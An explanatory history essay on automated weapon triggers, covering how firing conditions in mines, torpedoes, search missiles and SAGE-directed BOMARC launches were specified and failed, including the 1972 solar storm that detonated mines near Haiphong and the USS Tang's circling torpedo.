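# Early computer-controlled weapons and automated triggers: how firing conditions were specified and how they failed

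## What an automated trigger is

An automated trigger is a device or program that fires, launches or arms a weapon when preset conditions hold. People specify the conditions in a form that a machine can check, sometimes years in advance, and little or nothing is left for anyone to decide at the moment of firing. Contact mines already worked this way in the early twentieth century, exploding when a hull struck them. Homing torpedoes came later, then computer networks for air defence, combat systems on warships, and devices in and around the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union. The equipment these triggers needed ranged from a few underwater microphones to a computer the size of a building.

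### The parts of a trigger

A mine is a convenient first example because it has so few parts. The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo") mine in 1979 for use against Soviet submarines. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how it worked. The Navy would anchor the mine to the deep ocean floor and activate it. Its sensor was an upward-pointing sonar. Its condition was a rule to disregard surface ships and respond only to a particular type of acoustic signature, that of a hostile submarine. The authority to act came from the people who laid the mine and switched it on, and nobody had to give permission again. The action was the release of a torpedo, which then homed in on the submarine using its own sensor and rule. Triggers often form chains like this, in which one device's output starts the next.

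A trigger may also have a means of stopping it, but Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, mentions none for the CAPTOR mine. Once active, the mine could detect, classify and attack with no further human involvement. Work nevertheless rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the rule left out surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields lay and keep away. Only the rule about surface ships is part of the mine itself. The other reasons depend on its surroundings, and they would not protect a friendly submarine with an out-of-date chart. Designers who cannot build a way to call a weapon off tend instead to limit where it can act and for how long.

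Each part of an automated trigger can fail while the others work. A sensor can report an object that does not exist. It can also correctly detect a real object that meets a badly written condition, a problem that better hardware will not fix. The authority to fire can outlast the reason for it, as when a minefield stays live after a war. An order to stop can arrive too late. A device can also have a sensor and a condition but no authority to fire. Its output is then only a message to an officer, whose response depends on how far he trusts it.

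### False firing and failure to fire

A trigger can fire when it should not (a false firing) or fail to fire when it should. A stricter firing condition reduces false firings but increases failures to fire, and a looser one does the reverse. To reduce both at once, the designer needs a better sensor or a better rule.

US policy explicitly accepts this trade-off. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never engaging anything. It gives no number for an acceptable level. The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend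 to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

Nuclear weapon designers face a starker form of the same tension. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states that a weapon must always detonate on an intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, argues in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that it required the American military commands "to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted forces that could strike at any time, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States, and they wanted no serious accidents.

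Sandia National Laboratories (2018), which is responsible for the non-nuclear components of US nuclear weapons, lists "Ensure Always/Never" as part of its role. *Always/Never* (Curry, 2010), the laboratory's in-house documentary, follows its engineers' work on the problem through the accidents at Goldsboro in North Carolina, Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. In engineering practice, "never" means a very small probability, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* gives as a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear yield. But every lock or switch added to ensure "never" is one more component that has to work when the order is genuine.

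### A calculation with two sensors

Adding sensors seems an obvious remedy, and a simple calculation shows how much it helps. Suppose a trigger has two independent sensors, each of which gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when no target is present and misses 10% of real targets. The designer still has to choose a rule for combining their outputs.

If the rule requires both sensors, a false firing takes two false alarms at once, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But both sensors detect a real target only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the trigger fails to fire on 19% of targets. If the rule accepts either sensor, the trigger misses a target only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But false firings rise to 1.99% of harmless occasions, because the probability that neither sensor gives a false alarm is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%.

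| Rule | False firing | Failure to fire |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 10% |
| Both sensors must agree | 0.01% | 19% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1.99% | 1% |

Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and how often harmless objects pass. If a thousand harmless objects pass for every real target, a single sensor produces ten false firings per target. The "either" rule produces about twenty, and the "both" rule produces one for every ten targets. When real targets are rare, most firings can be false even if the sensor fires on only 1 percent of harmless objects.

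Multiplying the two sensors' error rates is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sensor makes an error in the other no more likely. This assumption fails when there is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared source, both sensors go wrong together on 0.1% of harmless occasions. The rule that requires both sensors then gives false firings at a rate of about 0.11%, some eleven times the calculated figure. If every false alarm has a shared source, the rate returns to 1% and the second sensor does not reduce false firings at all. Shared causes also weaken the looser rule's protection against failures to fire. If a jammer that blinds both sensors accounts for half of each one's misses, failures to fire rise from 1% to a little over 5%.

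Two sensors can fail together for ordinary reasons. The Department of Defense's directive lists software coding errors, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure, and any of these could affect both sensors at once. An enemy who understands the trigger will look for the ones that do. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the results therefore gives a false-firing rate that is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

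### Modes of human control

In manual operation, a person selects the target and fires, perhaps with help from instruments. In semi-automatic operation, the machine does part of the work, such as tracking or ranking objects, but a person still chooses what to attack. In supervised operation, the system engages on its own unless a person stops it. In fully automatic operation, it engages on its own and nobody can intervene.

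Soldiers and engineers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". As Work explains the terms, a system with a human in the loop performs a task and then waits for the user to act before continuing, while a system with a human on the loop can sense, decide and act by itself under the supervision of someone who can abort. If the operator is distracted, the display fails or a cable is cut, the first system will not fire, but the second still can. More broadly, engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault or lost signal prevents firing, and fail-deadly if it causes firing.

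The Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". This includes supervised systems, because they can still do so without the operator even though he can override them. (The original 2012 wording, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when the directive came out, was "a human operator".) A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft, so an operator who tells a system to attack anything of a certain type has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

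Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a target after a human activates it. By that test, a homing torpedo dropped on a submarine that the crew has already picked out is semi-autonomous, and CAPTOR, which waits on the sea floor for whatever might pass, is autonomous. The directive excludes mines, however, so it does not cover CAPTOR, the clearest example of an autonomous weapon.

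The directive also requires less than people commonly suppose. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) stresses that the American test concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the system is made of, and argues that it should therefore cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones.

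The term "automated trigger" covers more than any of these definitions. It includes devices that select no target, such as a switch inside a warhead that arms the bomb after the right sequence of events, or a computer that passes a launch order to a missile with fixed coordinates. Both can still operate when they should not, or fail to operate when they should. Even a semi-autonomous weapon may contain an automated trigger, since the directive lets the machine time the shot once an operator has picked the target.

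### Reasons for automating

Since the 1940s, militaries have given the same few reasons for automating the decision to fire. One is that a missile or diving aircraft arrives before a crew can detect it, discuss it and respond. Another is that there are too many targets for the crew to handle one by one. The directive covers both reasons when it exempts supervised defensive systems from its special senior review if they are used against "time-critical or saturation attacks". According to Work, the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first pushed the US military to automate parts of air defence, and the fear of atomic attack by bombers then sped up that automation.

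The remaining reason is that commanders may be dead or out of contact. Sagan's "always" includes retaliation after a catastrophic attack, which may well have killed the people authorized to order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to order retaliation after the loss of command. A milder version of the problem shapes drone design today. CSIS describes the radio link to the operator as the critical weakness of current unmanned systems, most of which become useless when jamming or terrain cuts it.

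Work also argues that machines could make fewer mistakes. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. The analysis is a good reason not to treat human judgement as error-free, but it provides little evidence about machines. Humans made most of the identifications in that war, so we would expect them to have made most of the errors however accurate machines were.

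The conditions usually given as reasons for automating a weapon also make it harder to stop. A crew with too little time to decide to fire also has little time to call off an engagement. An operator who cannot handle a large raid by hand will struggle to check each engagement the system proposes, and a commander who has been killed cannot cancel an attack. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". To do that, operators need enough time and information to know when to press the stop button, as well as the button itself.

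The main systems in the history that follows, in order of date, are these:

- May 1943: the American air-dropped torpedo Fido, which homed on the sound of submarines, makes its combat debut.
- 1956: the US Navy begins to develop the Naval Tactical Data System, which puts air-defence computers on ships.
- Late 1950s: SAGE, a computer network, starts to direct the air defence of the continental United States.
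- 1979: the Navy fields CAPTOR.
- Early 1980s: the Navy fields the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search an area of sea for a ship.
- 1980s: the US Army introduces Patriot and the Navy introduces Aegis, both air and missile defence systems with automatic modes, and the Soviet Union brings Perimeter into service.
- November 2012: the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the first version of the directive, takes effect.

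## Sensor conditions in mines, torpedoes and search missiles

People release some weapons, such as the CAPTOR mine, without knowing exactly what they will hit, or whether they will hit anything. Once the minelayer has sailed or the missile has left its tube, a sensor and a rule determine what the weapon does. The recurring problem is that something other than an enemy target can produce a signal that satisfies the rule.

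### Influence mines

The first naval mines fired on contact. *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975) begins with the gunpowder kegs that the American inventor David Bushnell set adrift on the Delaware in December 1777. Each keg had a gunlock that a light shock would release, whether the shock came from a ship or from a person handling the keg. The kegs drifted past the British ships, which had moved inshore because of ice, but one blew up a boat whose occupants had handled it carelessly.

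Later contact mines used the Hertz horn, a soft lead spike containing a glass tube of chemical solution. When a hull bends the horn, the glass breaks and the solution completes a battery circuit that fires the detonator. The mine fires only on contact, so a ship that passes a few feet away is safe.

In 1917 the US Navy adopted a device that extended a mine's reach with a floating copper wire. When a submarine's steel hull touched the wire, the two metals and the sea water formed a weak battery, and its current closed a relay that fired the mine. The Navy laid 56,611 of these mines between Scotland and Norway in 1918 to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. Hartmann, a former technical director of the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, estimates the danger from the area each mine had to cover, which was 200 feet wide and 300 feet deep, or 60,000 square feet. A submarine 25 feet in diameter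 would touch a 100-foot wire if it passed anywhere within 2,500 square feet, or 1/24 of that area. It therefore had a 23/24 chance of getting through one row, and a (23/24)¹⁴, or about 0.55, chance of getting through all fourteen. This gave it a 45% chance of striking a mine on the way out, and about a 30% chance of getting out and back.

That calculation holds only if every mine works. The Navy had hardly tested the design before committing to it, and 4 to 8% of the mines exploded soon after laying, or roughly 2,300 to 4,500 false firings. The barrier still sank six submarines in the last months of the war and damaged at least as many.

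True influence mines fire without contact. The German magnetic mine of 1939 lay on the seabed and responded when a steel hull disturbed the Earth's magnetic field. After the mine had settled, clockwork adjusted a set of springs until a magnetic needle balanced against the local field. A passing ship upset the balance, and the needle's movement fired the charge. The British learned this within weeks because a German aircraft dropped one of the mines on the mudflats of the Thames estuary in November 1939, and they took it apart.

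They then defeated the firing condition in two ways. Degaussing used electric coils on ships to cancel the hull's magnetism, so that the mine failed to fire when it should. The United States alone degaussed nearly 13,000 ships, at a cost of some $300 million. Tugs also towed long floating cables and passed a current through the sea between their ends. This produced a magnetic field like that of a large ship and set off mines with no ship above them. Minesweeping of this kind deliberately causes false firings, and any weapon is open to it once its firing rule is published or captured.

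Designers responded with a better sensor, a coil of wire around a magnetic rod. The coil produces a voltage only when the magnetic field through it changes, so it needs no adjustment to the local field, and its circuit can be built to respond only to a signal shaped like a ship's. But rocking on a mooring cable also changes the field through the coil, so a moored mine of this type would have set itself off. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory solved this with three coils at right angles to one another. Adding the squares of their outputs gives the square of the total field, B² = Bx² + By² + Bz², which stays the same however the mine turns.

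Mines can also detect ships by sound and pressure. An acoustic mine has an underwater microphone that picks up noise from machinery and propellers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, a ship's acoustic signature allows the mine to distinguish between many types of target. A pressure mine responds to the change in water pressure under a moving hull. This change grows with speed, so a slow ship may stay below the mine's threshold. Waves also change the pressure, which complicates the mine's design.

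American engineers therefore combined the pressure detector with a magnetic one and applied the "both sensors must agree" rule, so that the mine responded only when both signals were present. The two detectors' errors are close to independent here, because waves can set off only the pressure detector and a sweeper's cable only the magnetic one. Hartmann calls the combination virtually unsweepable. The United States held the mine back until very late in the Second World War for fear that the enemy would copy it, but the Germans turned out to have a similar device already. The United States also had a general policy against laying mines that it could not sweep itself. It relaxed this policy towards the end of the war and laid some mines in Japanese ports without any means of clearing them.

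Three settings govern when an influence mine is live and which ship it attacks:

- The ship counter adds one each time a signal meets the firing condition, and the mine explodes only at a preset number. If the number is five, a minesweeper has to make five convincing passes, and a channel that has stayed quiet through four of them is still dangerous. The price is that the first four real ships get through.
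- The arming delay keeps the mine inert for a time after laying. In 1904 the Russian minelayer *Yenisei* laid 300 mines off Port Arthur, blundered into her own field and sank, and Hartmann draws the lesson that a layer needs either good navigation or a delay.
- The self-neutralising timer, or steriliser, is a clock or a slow chemical cell that turns the mine into a dud after a set period, so that nobody has to sweep it.

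Sea water sometimes disables mines, as a steriliser is designed to do, but a disabled mine looks exactly like a working one from the outside. When Admiral Farragut's fleet attacked Mobile in 1864, a Confederate mine sank the leading ship within minutes. He ordered the other ships to continue, and no other mine fired because corrosion and wave action had ruined them.

### The solar storm of August 1972

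When the US Navy mined the approaches to Haiphong and other North Vietnamese ports in May 1972, it relied heavily on magnetic sensors. Many of the mines were Destructors, which were converted 500-pound bombs. According to Hartmann, a thin-film magnetometer developed in the 1960s made such conversions practical. Its high-frequency oscillator changed frequency when a target altered the surrounding magnetic field. The magnetometer cut the size and power needs of magnetic detection by a factor of at least ten and let aircraft drop the weapons without parachutes.

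An American plan for mining the ports, held by the National Security Archive, sets an arming delay of 72 hours so that ships of other countries could leave. A second planning document in the archive covers the Destructors, whose delay could not exceed 24 hours. Aircraft were to drop them at least 48 hours after the first mines, so that ships still had the full 72 hours. Greer (1997), in *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor*, a case study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, writes that the mines were set to sterilise themselves in less than six months. The Navy replaced them as they expired and eventually laid more than 11,000 near Haiphong.

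On 4 August the crew of an American aircraft near Hon La, south of Haiphong, watched 20 to 25 mines explode in about 30 seconds, though no ship was there. The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* reports that the crew also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water nearby. The mines had a self-destruct feature, but its shortest setting had another 30 days to run, so investigators looked for another cause. On 15 August the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, Admiral Bernard Clarey, asked about a theory that the sun was responsible, and Navy officers consulted space scientists in Colorado. The resulting report found "a high degree of probability" that solar activity had detonated the mines.

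The episode stayed obscure until Delores Knipp, an engineering professor, came across the declassified report. University of Colorado Boulder's *1972 solar storm triggered Vietnam War mystery* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues matched it with half-forgotten observations from the United States, Japan and Europe, which recorded four solar flares between 2 and 4 August. The largest launched a cloud of charged particles that reached the Earth in 14.6 hours, compared with two or three days for the ordinary solar wind, and disturbed the Earth's magnetic field. Knipp told the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2018) that the disturbance was probably strong enough to meet the mines' magnetic requirements for detonation.

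If she is right, no component failed. The magnetometers measured a real change in the magnetic field, and the change met the condition that engineers had written. The engineers had wrongly assumed that only a ship would produce such a change. This was also a common-cause failure, because the storm affected every mine with the same sensor and a similar setting in the same half-minute. A pressure detector in the same circuit would probably have prevented the failure, since a magnetic storm doesn't change the water pressure.

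The number of mines that fired is less certain. Eyewitness accounts support a figure in the dozens. If each patch of mud marked an explosion that the crew had just missed, the total at Hon La was around 45 to 55. UCAR's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018) gives a figure of more than two dozen, and Greer writes only of "a large number". Vice's *Giant Sun Storm During the Vietnam War Likely Exploded Dozens of Mines* mentions estimates from the time that the storm may have scrambled or detonated thousands, but these were guesses about minefields that nobody was watching.

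The August 1972 storm reached only −125 nanotesla on the Dst index, a common measure of magnetic storms on which a more negative number means a stronger storm. The storm of October 2003 reached −383. Scientists still disagree about why such a violent storm registered so weakly. The discrepancy is worrying for mine design, because an engineer who had checked the fuze against the index would have dismissed the August 1972 storm as unremarkable.

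Greer records that the Navy replaced the lost mines. The replacements restored the minefield but left it open to the same failure. In its own report, quoted by AGU, the Navy called the episode the first example of a major mining campaign meeting "the vagaries of nature".

### CAPTOR and the problem of classification

CAPTOR had to attack submarines but let ships pass, which was harder than the Destructor's task, which amounted to detecting a passing ship. Sondheimer's US Navy patent, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (1974), describes how a weapon of this design works. The capsule floats upright on its mooring at a chosen depth and listens passively. When it detects a possible target, it switches on an active sonar, which sends out sound, and classifies the target from the echo. If the target qualifies, the casing opens and releases the torpedo.

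It makes sense for the mine to listen passively before it sends an active pulse. Listening uses little power and does not reveal the mine, so it can continue for months. A pulse drains the battery and reveals the mine's position, but it can measure an object's range and direction, and so presumably its depth, which distinguishes a submarine from a ship better than noise alone. A submarine running on the surface would still be hard to tell from a ship.

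Accounts differ on how friendly submarines were protected from CAPTOR. The VP-4 Association's *MK 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a US Navy patrol squadron, states that the acoustic system was meant to ignore their signatures as well as surface craft. As noted above, Work attributed their protection to knowing where the minefields lay. Both may be true, but a navy that trusted the classifier completely would not need to keep its own submarines away.

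Analysts still disagree about whether a mine like this counts as an autonomous weapon, as Deveraux (2026) explains in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Paul Scharre, author of a well-known book on autonomous weapons, regards mines as automatic because they cannot move about in search of targets and have limited means of "deciding" whether to fire. The military analyst T. X. Hammes calls them essentially autonomous because they kill people without another human making that decision. Scharre's criteria fit a contact mine reasonably well but apply poorly to CAPTOR, because its torpedo moved and searched for its target, and its classification rule was more selective than those of some missiles that Scharre counts as autonomous.

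The U.S. Navy does not list CAPTOR among its mines in service, but it is actively developing Hammerhead, another encapsulated torpedo that would lie in wait for submarines. Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* reported that work on Hammerhead began in 2018. The mines in service are the Quickstrike family of converted bombs and heavier air-dropped mines, and a mine that a submarine launches from a distance.

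### Torpedoes that turn back

When a homing torpedo is released, the nearest target is usually the vessel that fired it, a problem that mines do not have. Designers therefore make the torpedo run straight ahead on its gyroscope for a set distance before the seeker begins to steer. Another device keeps the warhead unarmed until the torpedo has covered a separate minimum distance. The German T5, an acoustic torpedo that entered service in 1943, ran about 400 metres before it armed, and U-boat crews had orders to dive and keep silent after firing so that their propellers would not attract it.

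A minimum run gives limited protection because it depends on how far the torpedo has travelled, rather than its distance from the launch point. A torpedo that turns in a circle of 100 metres' radius covers about 630 metres and returns armed to where it started.

The American submarine USS *Tang* was sunk by her own torpedo in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24–25 October 1944. She had fired the last torpedo of her patrol at a transport that earlier hits had stopped. It was a Mark 18, an electric torpedo with no homing sensor, and should have held a straight course. Instead it broke the surface, curved to the left and kept turning. The captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but the torpedo struck near the after torpedo room. Of the 87 men aboard, 78 died, and the Japanese captured the other nine, including O'Kane. USS *Tullibee* had also been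 lost to her own circling torpedo seven months earlier.

The *Tang*'s torpedo met its warhead's firing conditions because it had run far enough to arm and had struck a hull. Those conditions did not include direction, which later torpedoes check. A guard against circular runs compares the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch and shuts the weapon down if it has turned too far. Some homing torpedoes also have a depth limit, which stops a weapon meant for submarines from climbing towards a surface ship. Each safeguard can also stop the warhead from firing when it should. A target that doubles back towards the firing submarine may lead the torpedo past its permitted angle, and one that comes shallow may escape above the depth limit.

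### Missiles and munitions that search

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile applied the same idea to ships beyond the horizon. A ship's crew would fire it towards an enemy vessel's reported position. When it reached the area, the missile switched on a radar and searched wherever the vessel might have moved during the flight. It then attacked what it found without human approval. Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, considers it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, but that description holds only if CAPTOR is left out.

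If the target steams at 30 knots and the missile takes half an hour to arrive, the target may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its reported position. The search area is therefore π × 15², or about 700 square nautical miles. If the flight takes an hour, the radius doubles and the area quadruples to about 2,800. Any delay between the report and the launch has the same effect as a longer flight.

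Other ships will be in that area too. Suppose the smaller circle contains five neutral ships, each with a 1% chance of meeting the missile's condition. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With the same density of traffic, the larger circle contains twenty neutral ships, and the chance rises to about 18%. The same seeker is more likely to make an error because it encounters more ships, so limits on area and time improve safety even when nobody can improve the sensor.

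The US Navy never fired the missile at an enemy and withdrew it in the 1990s. Deveraux, following Scharre, attributes the reluctance to use it partly to cost, since commanders hesitate to fire an expensive missile at a target whose position they do not know. Doubt about what else might have entered the area also discouraged its use. A commander who was sure that only the enemy was there usually knew enough to use an ordinary missile.

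The same doubt ended the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small American weapon designed to search for ground vehicles with a laser sensor and target-recognition software. It succeeded in tests, but Work, quoted by Deveraux, writes that the Department of Defense never fielded it because department leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

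A weapon with a much smaller search area met no such resistance. The US Army's Sense and Destroy Armor shell released two submunitions on parachutes, each of which scanned a circle about 150 metres across with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors and fired downwards at any vehicle it detected. American gunners used their limited stock in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The circle covers less than 0.02 square kilometres, while the half-hour circle in the example above covers about 2,400, more than 100,000 times as much. The submunition's rule was crude, but the gunners had already chosen the ground, and it could find something other than the intended target there only during its descent.

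The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, can search for hours. It is a drone with its own warhead and a seeker that detects radar transmissions. Its crew assign it an area to circle and need not know of any particular radar there. It dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored type, and destroys itself if none appears before its time runs out. The Tomahawk crew believed that a certain ship was in a certain direction, whereas a Harpy crew believe only that anything transmitting a matching signal in that area during those hours will be a proper target.

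The Harpy's condition is less likely to be met by a harmless object than that of a simple radar seeker, because few harmless objects transmit like an air-defence radar, while many harmless ships look much like a warship to the seeker. Deveraux considers attacking air defences the most straightforward task for hunting weapons for a similar reason. But a matching signal does not show whether the radar stands beside a hospital or who owns it, which matters when several countries have bought the same model. The enemy can also switch the radar off, which prevents the Harpy from attacking for as long as it stays off.

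Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop with all these weapons, because people design them, choose their targets and decide where and when to use them. He would assess human judgement by planning, authority and training rather than by what an operator can do after launch. This is a fair account of how Sense and Destroy Armor worked, but it becomes less convincing as the search gets longer, because the weapon continues to rely on the planner's knowledge as it goes out of date.

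In one of Deveraux's scenarios, armed drones hover over an enemy supply route, with permission to attack if they detect three or more vehicles or identify a bulk fuel carrier. A column of refugees in buses would meet the first condition. Deveraux would restrict the drones to a route that the enemy must use, and perhaps to certain hours. He notes that a commander could also switch them off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, which is a real improvement on a minefield. However, he allows the drones to continue if communications fail, when the commander could no longer switch them off and only the limits on area and time would remain.

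### The Hague rules of 1907

Governments tried to write such limits into law before most of these weapons existed. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 dealt with "automatic submarine contact mines". Its first article required a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control, a moored mine as soon as it broke loose from its cable, and a torpedo once it had missed its mark. Greer summarises the convention as outlawing free-floating mines, which is a little too strong, since the one-hour rule permits them. According to Hartmann, that rule was a compromise, because the United States and Great Britain had objected to automatic drifting mines and then agreed to accept them with a neutralising device.

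Other articles forbade laying contact mines off enemy ports with the sole purpose of intercepting merchant shipping, and required every possible precaution for peaceful ships. Countries at war were to give notice of danger zones as soon as military needs allowed, and to remove their mines after the war. A government could get around the ban on targeting merchant shipping by naming a second purpose. States that did not yet own mines of the approved type promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The convention applied only if every country in the war was a party to it.

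Even a navy that meant to comply depended on the safety device in its moored mines. This device is itself an automated trigger and can fail like any other. Its sensor is usually a switch that responds to water pressure or cable tension. In the North Sea in 1918, the Americans observed floating mines, sunken mines, dead mines and premature explosions, all from faults in the automatic parts. Nearly 100 vessels worked until September 1919 to clear the field, and one of several accidental explosions killed a minesweeper's captain. Thirty years later, some 3,000 mines, many of them of a 1904 pattern, delayed American operations at Wonsan in Korea for weeks.

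The convention's wording does not fit later weapons well. Read literally, it does not cover magnetic, acoustic or pressure mines, because they are not contact mines, yet these types did the most to cut off Japan's shipping in 1945. The torpedo rule protected neutral ships from a spent torpedo floating at the end of its run, but it would not have helped the *Tang*, whose torpedo was still running. A homing torpedo that passes its target and circles back for a second attempt has arguably not missed yet. A weapon like the Harpy has no target to miss until it finds one, so the only equivalent rule would be a fixed end to the search, and time limits have come up again in the present treaty talks.

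The American mining of 1972 nevertheless followed the convention's general idea in several respects, with a public warning, three days for ships to leave, and timers to limit how long the mines stayed dangerous. It is hard to tell how much the convention influenced these measures. Navies have their own reasons to want mines that expire, since live mines are hard to sweep, as they were in the North Sea. In 1972 President Nixon was also anxious not to sink a Soviet ship shortly before a summit in Moscow.

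In the plan in the National Security Archive, the planners also drew the convenient moral conclusion that, given the warning, any damage to ships would be "self inflicted", because the victims would have chosen to enter waters that the United States had openly declared unsafe. Greer is uneasy with this reasoning. He compares it to that of a man with a bomb on an aircraft who demands money and points out that nobody will be hurt if everyone agrees to his terms, though Greer grants that the comparison fails where the war has a just cause. A more practical objection is that the mines at Hon La exploded in August 1972 without any action by a ship, so the crew of a vessel nearby would have had no say in whether they went off.

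By the time the Paris agreement of January 1973 obliged the United States to clear the mines, timers had neutralised most of them on schedule. Ships have no way to tell that a mine's timer has run out, and the North Vietnamese did not know that most of these had. When they delayed the release of American prisoners, the Navy stopped its minesweeping until the releases resumed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* records that 27 merchant ships from the Soviet bloc and China had stayed in Haiphong for the rest of 1972 rather than risk the channel.

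## Launch orders sent by computer to BOMARC and Minuteman

A mine carries its own sensor and firing rule, but in the American air defences of the late 1950s, the radar, the computer and the missile were many miles apart, connected by telephone lines. A missile in its shelter could not detect a bomber. It responded to coded messages, so anything that produced the right message, or had the same electrical effect, could launch it.

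### From radar to missile

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) divided the continental United States and part of Canada into sectors, each with its own direction centre. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture by a historian and two men who had worked on SAGE, describes these centres as four-storey concrete blockhouses. Each had two computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. The first working program, in 1958, had about 250,000 lines of code. According to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2018), the Air Force began nearly two dozen military command and control systems in the late 1950s, and most of them descended from SAGE in some way.

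Radar stations sent their data to the centre in digital form. The computer turned the data into tracks, each a record of one detected object, and worked through its whole program every 15 seconds. Operators watched the tracks and referred any they could not identify to colleagues, who decided whether they were hostile. A weapons director then chose a weapon for each hostile track and handed the task to an intercept director, who launched a fighter or a missile. The computer calculated the course and sent the guidance commands.

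When an audience member asked whether SAGE could launch without human intervention, Earnest replied that it always needed these two levels of decision. The historian Edwards added that the designers had considered doing without them. Earnest also thought that jamming would have crippled the tracking in a real attack.

The sender and receiver of a coded command must interpret it the same way. On the radio link to the fighters, one contractor built the transmitter and another the receiver. They agreed on the number of bits for each item, but the specification did not state which end of a number came first. The bits 0011 mean 3 when read in one direction and 12 in the other, so one contractor had to redesign its equipment. A correctly coded command can also be wrong for the weapon. In Thelen's *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' accounts, a former fighter pilot recalls an exercise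 in which someone sent the "return to base" command to a simulated nuclear-armed missile. The missile turned round and headed home, and the Air Force disabled that command for it.

Davis's *Tinker History* describes BOMARC as the first long-range, ground-based anti-aircraft missile. Its nuclear warhead had a yield of 7 to 10 kilotons. In 1955 the Air Force planned to deploy 4,800 of the missiles at 40 sites, but McMullen's official history, *Interceptor Missiles 1962-1963*, records that it built only eight sites. A rocket lifted the missile, ramjet engines carried it at 65,000 feet or higher, and SAGE steered it by radio until the missile's own radar took over for the final dive.

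Each missile lay flat in a concrete shelter with an opening roof. Ray, in *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, another official history, gives the reaction time as two minutes for the first model, the A, and 30 seconds for its successor, the B. The missile went through two stages on the ground, and each had its own conditions, which Earnest (1989), in *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, sets out:

- To erect, which meant rising to a vertical position, the missile needed a launch command from SAGE. The site's control switch also had to be set to "operate", because the "test" setting blocked both erection and launch.
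- To launch, it also needed a complete set of guidance commands, including direction, speed and altitude, within a limited time. If any were missing, it aborted.

### The two defects

Les Earnest worked on SAGE at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory from 1956 to 1960. A 2017 lecture notice from the Computer History Museum lists him as a project engineer and system designer. On an online forum about the risks of computers, he described two defects in 1989, about thirty years after the events.

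The first was in a test feature designed by Boeing, the missile's manufacturer. With the switch set to "test", the equipment generated artificial launch commands so that technicians could check the missile's electronics. The commands left each tested missile ready to launch. If someone then turned the switch back to "operate" without resetting every missile individually, all the tested missiles would erect and launch at once. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed this while reviewing the design, and Boeing corrected it.

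The missiles would have responded correctly to their inputs, since they had a full set of commands and the switch was at "operate". The designers had not made the equipment discard test commands when the test ended. Ray writes that the Department of Defense later, in 1961, allowed crews to use the real launch switch in readiness checks, but only if they had first made the missile inert. This precaution would have limited the damage from such an error.

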